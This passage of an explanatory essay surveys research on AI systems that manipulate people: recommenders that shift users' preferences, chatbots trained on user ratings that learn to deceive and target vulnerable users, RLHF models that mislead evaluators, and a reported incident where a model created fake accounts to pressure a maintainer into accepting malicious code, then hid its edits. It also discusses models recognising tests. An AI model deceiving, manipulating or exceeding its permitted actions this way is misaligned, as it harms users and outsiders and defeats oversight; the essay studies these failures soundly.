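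A rough calculation shows why this pays. Thirty left-wing posts would get the most left-wing user to click 30 × 0.4 = 12 times. Suppose instead that the system shows seven left-wing posts, then eight right-wing ones, and that these eight are enough to raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to 75%. With left-wing posts for the remaining 15 steps, the expected total is

(7 × 0.4) + (8 × 0.1) + (15 × 0.75) ≈ 15 clicks.

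A system that looked only one step ahead would never show this user a right-wing post once it had learned the user's tastes.

The simulation shows that tampering was the most rewarding policy for these five users, but not that a large commercial system would learn it. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. Companies with large recommenders would more likely use deep Q-learning, which relies on neural networks and has no such guarantee. It could settle on a good policy that leaves users alone and never learn the higher-reward one that polarises them.

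### When the person who judges has changed

Clicks are only a stand-in for what people want. Using the user's honest judgement of each action instead would not necessarily solve the problem, because a system can change people's judgements too.

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people whose judgements change. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* is a tuple

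M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R*θ*⟩

where:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states *θ* that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *s′* and the person to *θ′* when the system takes action *a* in *s* and *θ*.
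- R*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward that a person in cognitive state *θ* would give to that step.

There is a separate reward function for every cognitive state, so the same event can have several different rewards depending on who judges it.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original views at the next step. These are his ratings of the two actions:

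| Action | Bob with his original views | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

With his original views, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see them.

Suppose that the system receives the rating Bob gives at each moment. Over a horizon of H steps, its total reward is

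R*θ*₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + R*θ*₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … , with H terms,

where *θ*₀, *θ*₁ and so on are Bob's cognitive states at each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise a total like this, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original views. Every later one scores +100. The totals are:

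| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The system follows Bob's ratings exactly and falsifies none of them, and he is sincerely pleased with nine of the ten steps.

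One objection is that the example depends on the numbers. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should have rated it −1,000, and then the system would have left him alone over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets Bob's earlier self choose a number large enough to outweigh his later self's ratings. The later self could respond by raising his own rating, and so on. Adding the ratings also assumes that −100 from one version of Bob and +100 from another are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

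We also can't conclude from the numbers that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about an AI personal trainer. When Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, she rates a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would think the trainer should nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, something outside the model must explain the difference.

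### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Here, the "natural shift" is how a person's cognitive state would have changed if the system had always done nothing. On their definition, a policy influences the person if it makes that state change differently from the natural shift. Training gives an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy does this.

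This definition covers more than control incentives because it includes side effects. In the example where the angry post gets six clicks whatever the reader's mood, the system has no control incentive on the mood. But if the reader would have stayed calm without the system, Carroll and colleagues would still say that training gives an incentive for influence, because the best policy makes the reader angry.

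The theorem covers cases with a limited number of possible states, no chance events, and two cognitive states: the original one, *θ*₀, and a changed one, *θ*₁. The person moves to *θ*₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and can never move back. Write r̄(π, *s*, *θ*) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from *s* and *θ*. Let *s*₀ be the starting state of the world, *s*₁ the state just after the influencing action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

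r̄(π, *s*₁, *θ*₁) − max r̄(π₀, *s*₀, *θ*₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ in Π₀. Then, if the horizon is long enough, a system that maximises the total of the person's ratings at each moment has an incentive to influence them.

If the system can get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change the person. This is because the system gives up a fixed amount of reward to change someone, while the extra reward keeps growing. For the same reason, partisan stories increased the news app's total reward only over a horizon of more than 30 stories.

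The same arithmetic applies to Bob, because the system can keep him a conspiracy theorist by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. The theorem doesn't strictly cover his case, though, because he returns to his original views when the system does nothing.

The theorem is about a model of a person, and it leaves open the main questions about deployed recommenders. "Long enough" could be very long. If a recommender had to give up 50 clicks to gain an extra thousandth of a click per story, it would need 50,000 stories to break even. The theorem does not establish that real people's tastes shift in ways that make them more rewarding to serve, or that the shift lasts. It also concerns optimal policies, which a real system may never find.

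Even the comparison with doing nothing is awkward for a recommender, because a feed has to show people something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Developers could prevent some kinds of influence by shortening the system's horizon. A system that looks three steps ahead cannot learn in training to carry out a plan that takes ten, and it won't give up reward now for a benefit that arrives after its horizon ends. For example, the system leaves Bob alone when its horizon is two steps.

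But a system can gain from clickbait within a single step. Suppose that a user who trusts a site clicks on 60% of misleading headlines and 40% of accurate ones. After seeing one misleading headline, the user becomes disillusioned and then clicks on only 10% of all headlines. (Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of case; the percentages here are invented.) A system that looks one step ahead chooses the misleading headline. A system that looks two steps ahead expects 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 clicks if it starts with the misleading headline, but 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 if it starts with an accurate one and then shows the misleading one. Here the longer horizon is better for the user, at least at first, because the system takes into account the trust it would lose.

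The system shows a misleading headline at the end because its plan stops there, so it doesn't count any later clicks it might lose. A system that makes a new two-step plan before every headline never reaches the last step of a plan, so it always shows accurate headlines. Two systems that plan the same number of steps ahead can therefore treat their users differently, depending on whether they plan once or replan before each headline.

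YouTube explored using a longer horizon, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could encourage other kinds of influence, such as getting users addicted, which takes many steps to produce results. They do not claim that YouTube's system learned to do this.

There may not even be a single threshold above or below which influence stops being optimal. In one of their examples, influencing someone brings a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Doing nothing brings 1 per step. Influence yields more total reward over horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less over shorter or longer ones. In another example, which they call contrived, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would have to know which kinds of influence are possible and at which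 horizons each is optimal.

Shortening the horizon helps even less if the system receives its reward after the influence has worked. Suppose Bob rates the system only at the end of a single step. If it has done nothing, he still has his original views and gives it 10. If it has shown him conspiracy theories, he is now a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100. The system no longer incurs the loss of 100 that protected him over short horizons, because he doesn't rate the conspiracy theories until they have changed his views.

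Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this case, because raters judge a chatbot's answer when it may already have flattered or misled them. The resemblance is only approximate, since reading one answer rarely changes a person as much as Bob changes, and a rater who compares two answers may notice in one what the other leaves out.

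## Do language models manipulate people without being told to?

Language models have manipulated people, or tried to, without being told to. This can happen in three ways. A model can imitate manipulative text that people wrote. If it is trained on people's approval, it can learn that manipulation gets good ratings. Or it can manipulate someone during another task because it needs their cooperation.

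The evidence is strongest for training on approval, because researchers have produced manipulation that way in controlled experiments. The best evidence for manipulation as a means of completing a task is an incident from July 2026 and the replays that followed it. The effect of imitation is hard to isolate because almost every model the public uses was also trained on approval.

### What models pick up from human text

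The 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues notes that models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour. Researchers can test a model before RLHF to find out what it learned from the text alone. Perez, Ringer and colleagues did this for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Their test questions began with a user's self-description that made the user's politics obvious, then asked for the model's opinion on a disputed issue. Large models tended to give the answer that such a user would like, and models without RLHF did so about as much as models with a lot of it.

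A model can become sycophantic even if no one rewards sycophancy. One plausible explanation is that people who announce their politics online mostly get replies from people who share them, so a model trained to predict text learns to predict agreement.

RLHF may still make sycophancy worse. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people who compare two answers tend to favour the one that matches the user's views, and sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reviewed this work in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) and thought it was still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the training text.

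The two sources also interact. Training on approval can only strengthen replies that a model already gives sometimes. The model learns from many examples of flattery, guilt trips and excuses in human text, and the ratings then affect which of these it uses often.

### Training a model on thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies have good reasons to train models on their own users' ratings. Users rate answers for free, while paid raters are expensive, and a product that pleases its users tends to keep them. Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a model would learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

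1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, scores the replies.
3. The conversations with especially high scores count as a thumbs up, and those with especially low scores as a thumbs down.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give replies like the first group and less likely to give replies like the second.

The updated model then starts the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from ratings of single answers, whereas ordinary RLHF needs people to compare two answers to the same question, which users of a chat program rarely do.

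Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

- **Therapy-style talk.** A user wants to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and gives good ratings for support. The model learned to encourage users and to leave out the dangers. It encouraged violence and theft as well as drug use, and even offered advice on how to go about them.
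- **Booking a ticket.** The model tries to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users rate the model badly if it mentions the error. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried to book, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.
- **Advice on a decision.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In this simulation, users who go ahead enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to play down the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
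- **Political questions.** A user's question reveals an opinion. The model already tended to agree with users, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the original model had behaved well except in some of its advice on decisions, and their method relies on chance variation between replies rather than a search for new strategies. Training on the ratings must have amplified slight differences in how encouraging the replies were.

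Some of this manipulation is plain deception, such as telling a user that a failed booking succeeded. Asking whether the user really wants to visit New York in such bad weather may involve no false statement, but the user doesn't know that the question is meant to hide a failure. It counts as manipulation on most of the definitions that don't require a lie, as do the accurate reports of plane crashes.

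Williams and colleagues call what the model learned *feedback gaming*. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Their model mostly exploited judgements that users already made badly, without needing to change the users first.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test the theoretical prediction that longer horizons encourage more influence. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the model did not become noticeably more harmful than it had with one or two steps. They attribute this to weaknesses in their method, but the result at least shows that a model can learn to manipulate people without any long-term planning.

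### Targeting a vulnerable few

In some of these settings, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user rewards bad behaviour. That is reasonable for the booking, where no user can see the error, but much less so for therapy-style talk, where many people would rate a difficult truth more highly than encouragement to take drugs. They therefore repeated the therapy part of the experiment with two kinds of user. The "gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and gave good ratings for sound advice.

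When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the proportion of gameable users fell. In one demonstration, the same model treated one user responsibly and another harmfully, although their problems were nearly identical and they differed only in character. The model could also distinguish the two groups when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, by using other differences between them.

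A simplified example shows why training has this result. Suppose that two of 100 users give a thumbs up only for harmful encouragement, and the other 98 give one only for good advice.

| What the model does | Thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Advises everyone well | 98 |
| Encourages the two and advises the rest well | 100 |

A model that can't tell its users apart gets the most reward by advising everyone well. If it can tell them apart, training rewards it for treating vulnerable users differently. Anything that helps a model adapt to individuals, such as a memory of past conversations, therefore also helps it identify the people who will reward it for harming them.

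Such a model is hard to catch because a tester who behaves like an average user will get good advice every time. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often barely different from the original model's, even for models trained only with gameable users. For models trained with 2% gameable users, there was no difference. Checking the training conversations works better, at least when the harm is obvious, but outsiders don't usually have access to them.

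### Why the obvious remedies backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user ratings without the manipulation. In the first, they mixed standard safety data (examples of harmless and harmful replies) into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was getting better. The models probably learned how to behave in general from the safety data while still learning from the ratings how to behave with particular users.

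They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They gave it either a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

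In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which the judge often failed to recognise as harmful. This is arguably worse, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never realise that a chatbot mentioned the weather to put them off going. In therapy-style conversations, the judge recognised and removed most of the harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

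These results make sense if we think of the judge as part of the reward. With a filter in place, the model learns best from replies that both please the user and get past the judge. Honest, helpful replies can do both, but so can subtle enough manipulation. A better judge than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even by 2024 standards, would leave less room for such manipulation.

### Did the model intend to manipulate?

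Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning privately before replying. Its training had never rewarded written reasoning. Writing it out almost never led the model to avoid the harmful behaviour. The reasoning nearly always justified the behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the user's situation, and it often supported deceiving users for what it described as their own good. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

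If this text were an accurate record of how the model chose its replies, it would be evidence of an intention to manipulate. But other research has found that models' written reasoning can omit or misstate what drives their answers, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The difference in how the model treated otherwise similar users seems better evidence of functional intent, because it matches what each kind of user would reward and doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself.

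### The objection that the users were simulated

In this experiment, a language model played the users and produced the ratings, and no real person took part. In three of the four settings, it was the same model that Williams and colleagues were training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers instructed it on how to play each user, so they could have built the problem into the experiment by inventing users who reward harm.

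Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and they call their setting for advice on decisions unrealistic. They argue mainly that the ratings only have to be realistic for a small minority, because the model learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up 2% of the total. People may also give misleading ratings because they like agreement, rate a conversation before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the chatbot did. An experiment with real users would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify ethically if the chatbot was expected to encourage some of them to take drugs.

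This answers part of the objection. One user in fifty could plausibly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. But a model can learn to target these users only if it can recognise them from what they write and they rate conversations often and consistently enough for the pattern to affect training. The simulated users met both conditions by design. Real users often don't rate anything, and those who do may be inconsistent. The experiment shows that ratings of this kind are enough to teach a model targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real users.

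Williams and colleagues found the same kind of change in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), more than three times as many as the Llama model has, so the result doesn't depend on one model. All of these are small models from 2024. A more capable model might resist such training better because its safety training is better, or it might exploit the ratings more effectively because it understands people better. We can't tell which from this experiment.

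### Models that mislead real evaluators

At about the same time, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did an experiment with real people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary RLHF to train models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. In the reading task, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the simple checks that evaluators tended to run. Nobody had asked the models to mislead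 anyone, but training rewarded answers that looked right, and making wrong answers look right was one way to earn that reward.

Williams and colleagues use this study to support their own. They argue that users should be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a model gets information about the user during a conversation. It usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. If RLHF misleads even raters, this study's results with real raters may underestimate how much it would mislead users.

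That seems right about the incentive, but the two studies differ in other ways. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had little time, and people who could check an answer for an hour would catch more mistakes. Accepting a faulty program is also a very different harm from going back to drugs, and the study doesn't show that real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

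On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost everything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

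OpenAI's explanation is close to what we would expect from the experiments. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked helpful when tested separately, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped it. The new model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' positive response. That response was poor evidence that the model was safe, because a sycophantic model will do well in any trial that measures whether users like it.

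The episode is the best-known case of a deployed model that became more sycophantic after training on its users' ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for a version without the new reward, so the reward's effect can't be isolated from the published results. By Klenk's indifference test, the flattery was probably manipulative. Susser and colleagues would count it as manipulation only where users didn't realize what was happening, and many realized within days.

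Signs of the problem also appear on companion apps. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. This training may have contributed, but such apps also attract more lonely and distressed people than most software, which could explain the pattern too.

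### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looked for related harms in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. An AI system checked the conversations for signs that Claude might be leading people to a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. In some conversations, for example, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users apparently sent word for word.

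Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. But if a service had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in two thousand would mean 50,000 severe cases daily.

The study measured the potential for harm, as judged from the text, and in most cases nobody can know what the user did next. It also doesn't show that Claude was steering anyone towards an aim of its own. Many of these users wanted Claude to agree with them or tell them what to do, and it did.

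It found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. Real users therefore do, to some extent, give the kind of ratings that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. A developer who trained a model on raw approval would reward some of the conversations that most needed correcting.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

The most serious known case of unprompted manipulation has little to do with approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it challenged several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 attempts. It lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's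 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, after failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It believed that a machine in the network used the project's software. The project's owners had nothing to do with the test. One of the project's maintainers had to approve any change, so Mythos 5 invented several people and used their accounts to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

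This combined trickery with pressure. The maintainer was meant to believe that several independent people wanted the change, and to find it awkward to refuse them all. Winning approval was an intended step by Ward and colleagues' test, since inventing the people would presumably have served no purpose if the code had already been in the project. Because the maintainer refused, the case fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation but not Kenton and colleagues', which requires a response that benefits the system.

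Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI had not thought that necessary for a model with safety training. As it usually did in such tests, AISI had also given the model open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution seem off limits. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this made the challenge very hard or even impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some attempts with correct instructions. Anthropic, which published its own assessment in October, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

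### Did it think the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were fictional, the case would be much weaker evidence of how it treats real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access.

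A model working on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue the task with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer. When asked, after about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every attempt, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

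So the model could give the right answer when asked, but the answer had little effect on what it did. Five of the other models in the comparison showed the same inconsistency to some degree. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model whether it would manipulate someone is a poor way to find out.

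They also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional, and listed 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. Mythos 5, for example, noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It gave invalid reasons more often than any other model in this comparison, and they all supported the conclusion that would allow it to continue.

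Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, a term Williams and colleagues had used two years earlier for a much smaller model. In both cases the reasoning favoured whatever the model was already inclined to do. In the earlier experiment, training on ratings created the inclination. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's inclination came from training that rewards completed tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. Their explanation is plausible, because a system rewarded for finishing tasks has an incentive to influence anyone whose cooperation it needs.

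### Do newer models do the same?

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
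| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates measure how often a model was willing to harm outsiders to finish a task, not how often it manipulated people. Manipulating a maintainer was one way of doing that harm, but some models delivered malicious code without trying to influence a human reviewer.

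Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Low rates can have different causes. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

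The results for the newest models are hard to interpret because many of these models suspected a test. In 89% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt. The later Anthropic models may have behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of attempts, but its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the later models had become safer or had only become better at recognising tests.

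Better results on one kind of dishonesty don't guarantee better results on another. In its system card for Mythos 5.1 (the document that describes a model's safety tests), Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more likely to comply when a company instructed it to lie. This may not count as manipulation, and if it does, the company ordered it, but the person who hears the false claim can be misled either way.

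Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, has continued to grow. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, it found this awareness shaping a choice in 43% of test conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, it is unclear how far a good score on a manipulation test applies to conversations the model treats as real.

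## Why has research tied manipulation to so few AI techniques?

A 2020 study of the research literature found that researchers had connected manipulation with only a few kinds of AI. Most of the evidence so far concerns recommenders and language models that learn from people's clicks or ratings. We might expect a wider range, because no definition of manipulation requires a system to learn in that way. The narrow range could be due to the nature of manipulation, or to how researchers had studied the problem and how the study counted their papers.

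### How the 2020 study worked

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues asked whether safety researchers were covering the right combinations of AI methods and problems. They distinguished *techniques*, the methods for building AI, from *artefacts*, the kinds of system built with them. Neural networks are a technique, while a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) is an artefact. A safety problem can depend on both. For example, it is hard to tell why a classifier gave a certain answer if it is a deep neural network, but much easier if it is a simple decision tree.

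They drew up a list of 14 techniques from earlier studies of keywords in AI research. It includes neural networks, reinforcement learning, natural language processing, planning and evolutionary methods. For the artefacts, researchers from several disciplines each wrote their own list, then revised the lists until they largely agreed. They ended up with ten artefacts, including:

- **agents**, which perceive their surroundings and act, such as self-driving cars;
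- **estimators**, which turn an input into an estimate, such as face recognition systems and news feeds;
- **dialoguers**, which hold conversations to get information, explain things or change behaviour, such as sales chatbots;
- **extenders**, which add to someone's abilities, such as memory aids for people with dementia.

They also sorted safety problems into 22 issues. Manipulation was one, with the examples "Nudging, fake news, manipulative agents".

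Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then searched AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It held about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research documents and most of the rest came from the media. Filtering for over 100 safety terms left about 21,000 documents, only about 1,500 of them research papers. The researchers then took safety-related research papers from 2010 to 2018 and counted how many mentioned both a given technique and a given safety issue. For example, a paper that mentioned "GAN" (a type of neural network that can generate realistic images) and "fake news" would add one to the count linking neural networks and manipulation.

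Reliability and robustness was by far the most common issue. Like other broad issues, such as privacy and trust, it was linked to many techniques, while less common issues were linked to fewer. Papers on adversarial attacks, which fool a system with specially designed inputs, mentioned only neural networks, and papers on value alignment mentioned only reinforcement learning. Manipulation was also among the less common issues, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues called its links more surprising but didn't explain why. A diagram shows the links, but the text doesn't name the techniques linked to manipulation.

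They treated missing links as possible gaps in the research, not as proof that only a few techniques can produce manipulation. They recommended more work on the less common issues.

### Gaps that counting can create

A rare topic will tend to have few links in a count like this, whatever the topic is. Suppose that 5% of safety papers mention evolutionary methods, and that 20 papers concern manipulation. (Both numbers are invented.) If the two subjects are unrelated, the chance that none of the 20 papers mentions evolutionary methods is

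0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If eight of the 14 techniques were equally uncommon, we would expect about three of them to have no link to manipulation by chance alone. For an issue with 300 papers, the chance that a given one of these techniques would have no link is only about one in five million. The broad issues may have had more links partly because they had more papers. The archive contained only about 1,500 safety-related research papers, while there were 308 possible pairs of technique and issue.

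Another of the study's results suggests that the archive missed a good deal of work. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration and side effects. But reinforcement learning systems learn by trying things out, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already discussed how to do this safely in 2016. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and found that safe reinforcement learning was one of the four main clusters of terms. Some of those papers appeared after 2018, so the comparison isn't exact.

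Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that AI Topics might not cover the places where researchers publish such work. Its research documents came from 11 sources, including *Nature*, *Science* and *New Scientist*, but no philosophy or law journals and no conferences on recommender systems or interface design. If the archive could miss much of the work on safe exploration, it could easily miss a smaller literature on manipulation.

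Keywords cause further trouble. In robotics, "manipulation" means handling objects, so a search for the word alone would return many papers about robot arms. A narrower phrase such as "manipulative agents" avoids this but misses papers that describe the problem in other words. Several of the study's other issues could also have attracted work on manipulation or closely related subjects:

| Issue | Some of the study's examples | Related work that could fall under it |
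|---|---|---|
| Reward problems | Reward corruption, tampering | Recommenders that change users to get more clicks |
| Problem shift | Distributional shift | Recommenders that change their own audience |
| Dependency | Cognitive atrophy, lack of independence | Chatbots that encourage users to rely on them |
| Authenticity and obfuscation | Impersonation, fake media | Chatbots that claim to be human |
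| Malicious use | Malign uses of AI, hacking | Scams that people write with AI |

Two later papers show how this could happen. The title of Krueger and colleagues' paper includes "distributional shift", and the title of Kasirzadeh and Evans's includes "tampering", but neither mentions manipulation. A paper could be counted under several issues, so these two might still have been counted under manipulation because of their abstracts.

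The category also included papers about fake news, many of which concern people who spread it or programs that detect it. A paper on detecting fake news with a neural network would count toward the link between neural networks and manipulation, even though it isn't about the network manipulating anyone. So some of the few links the study found may have had nothing to do with systems that manipulate people of their own accord.

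Finally, the latest of the papers is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. They predate Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives and Kenton and colleagues' work on language agents.

### One message, three ways of producing it

Counting problems could explain why research has tied manipulation to so few techniques, even if manipulation depended heavily on technique. But a list of techniques may also be a poor guide to manipulation, because whether a message manipulates someone depends on how it influences that person, and very different methods can produce the same message.

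Imagine a language-learning app that wants to win back people who have stopped using it. It could choose its greetings in three ways:

- **An A/B test.** Staff write two greetings, "Your next lesson is ready" and "Your teacher is disappointed in you". They send each to 10,000 people and keep the one that brings more of them back.
- **A click predictor.** Staff write 50 greetings. A program learns from past clicks which greeting each person is most likely to open, and the company retrains it every week.
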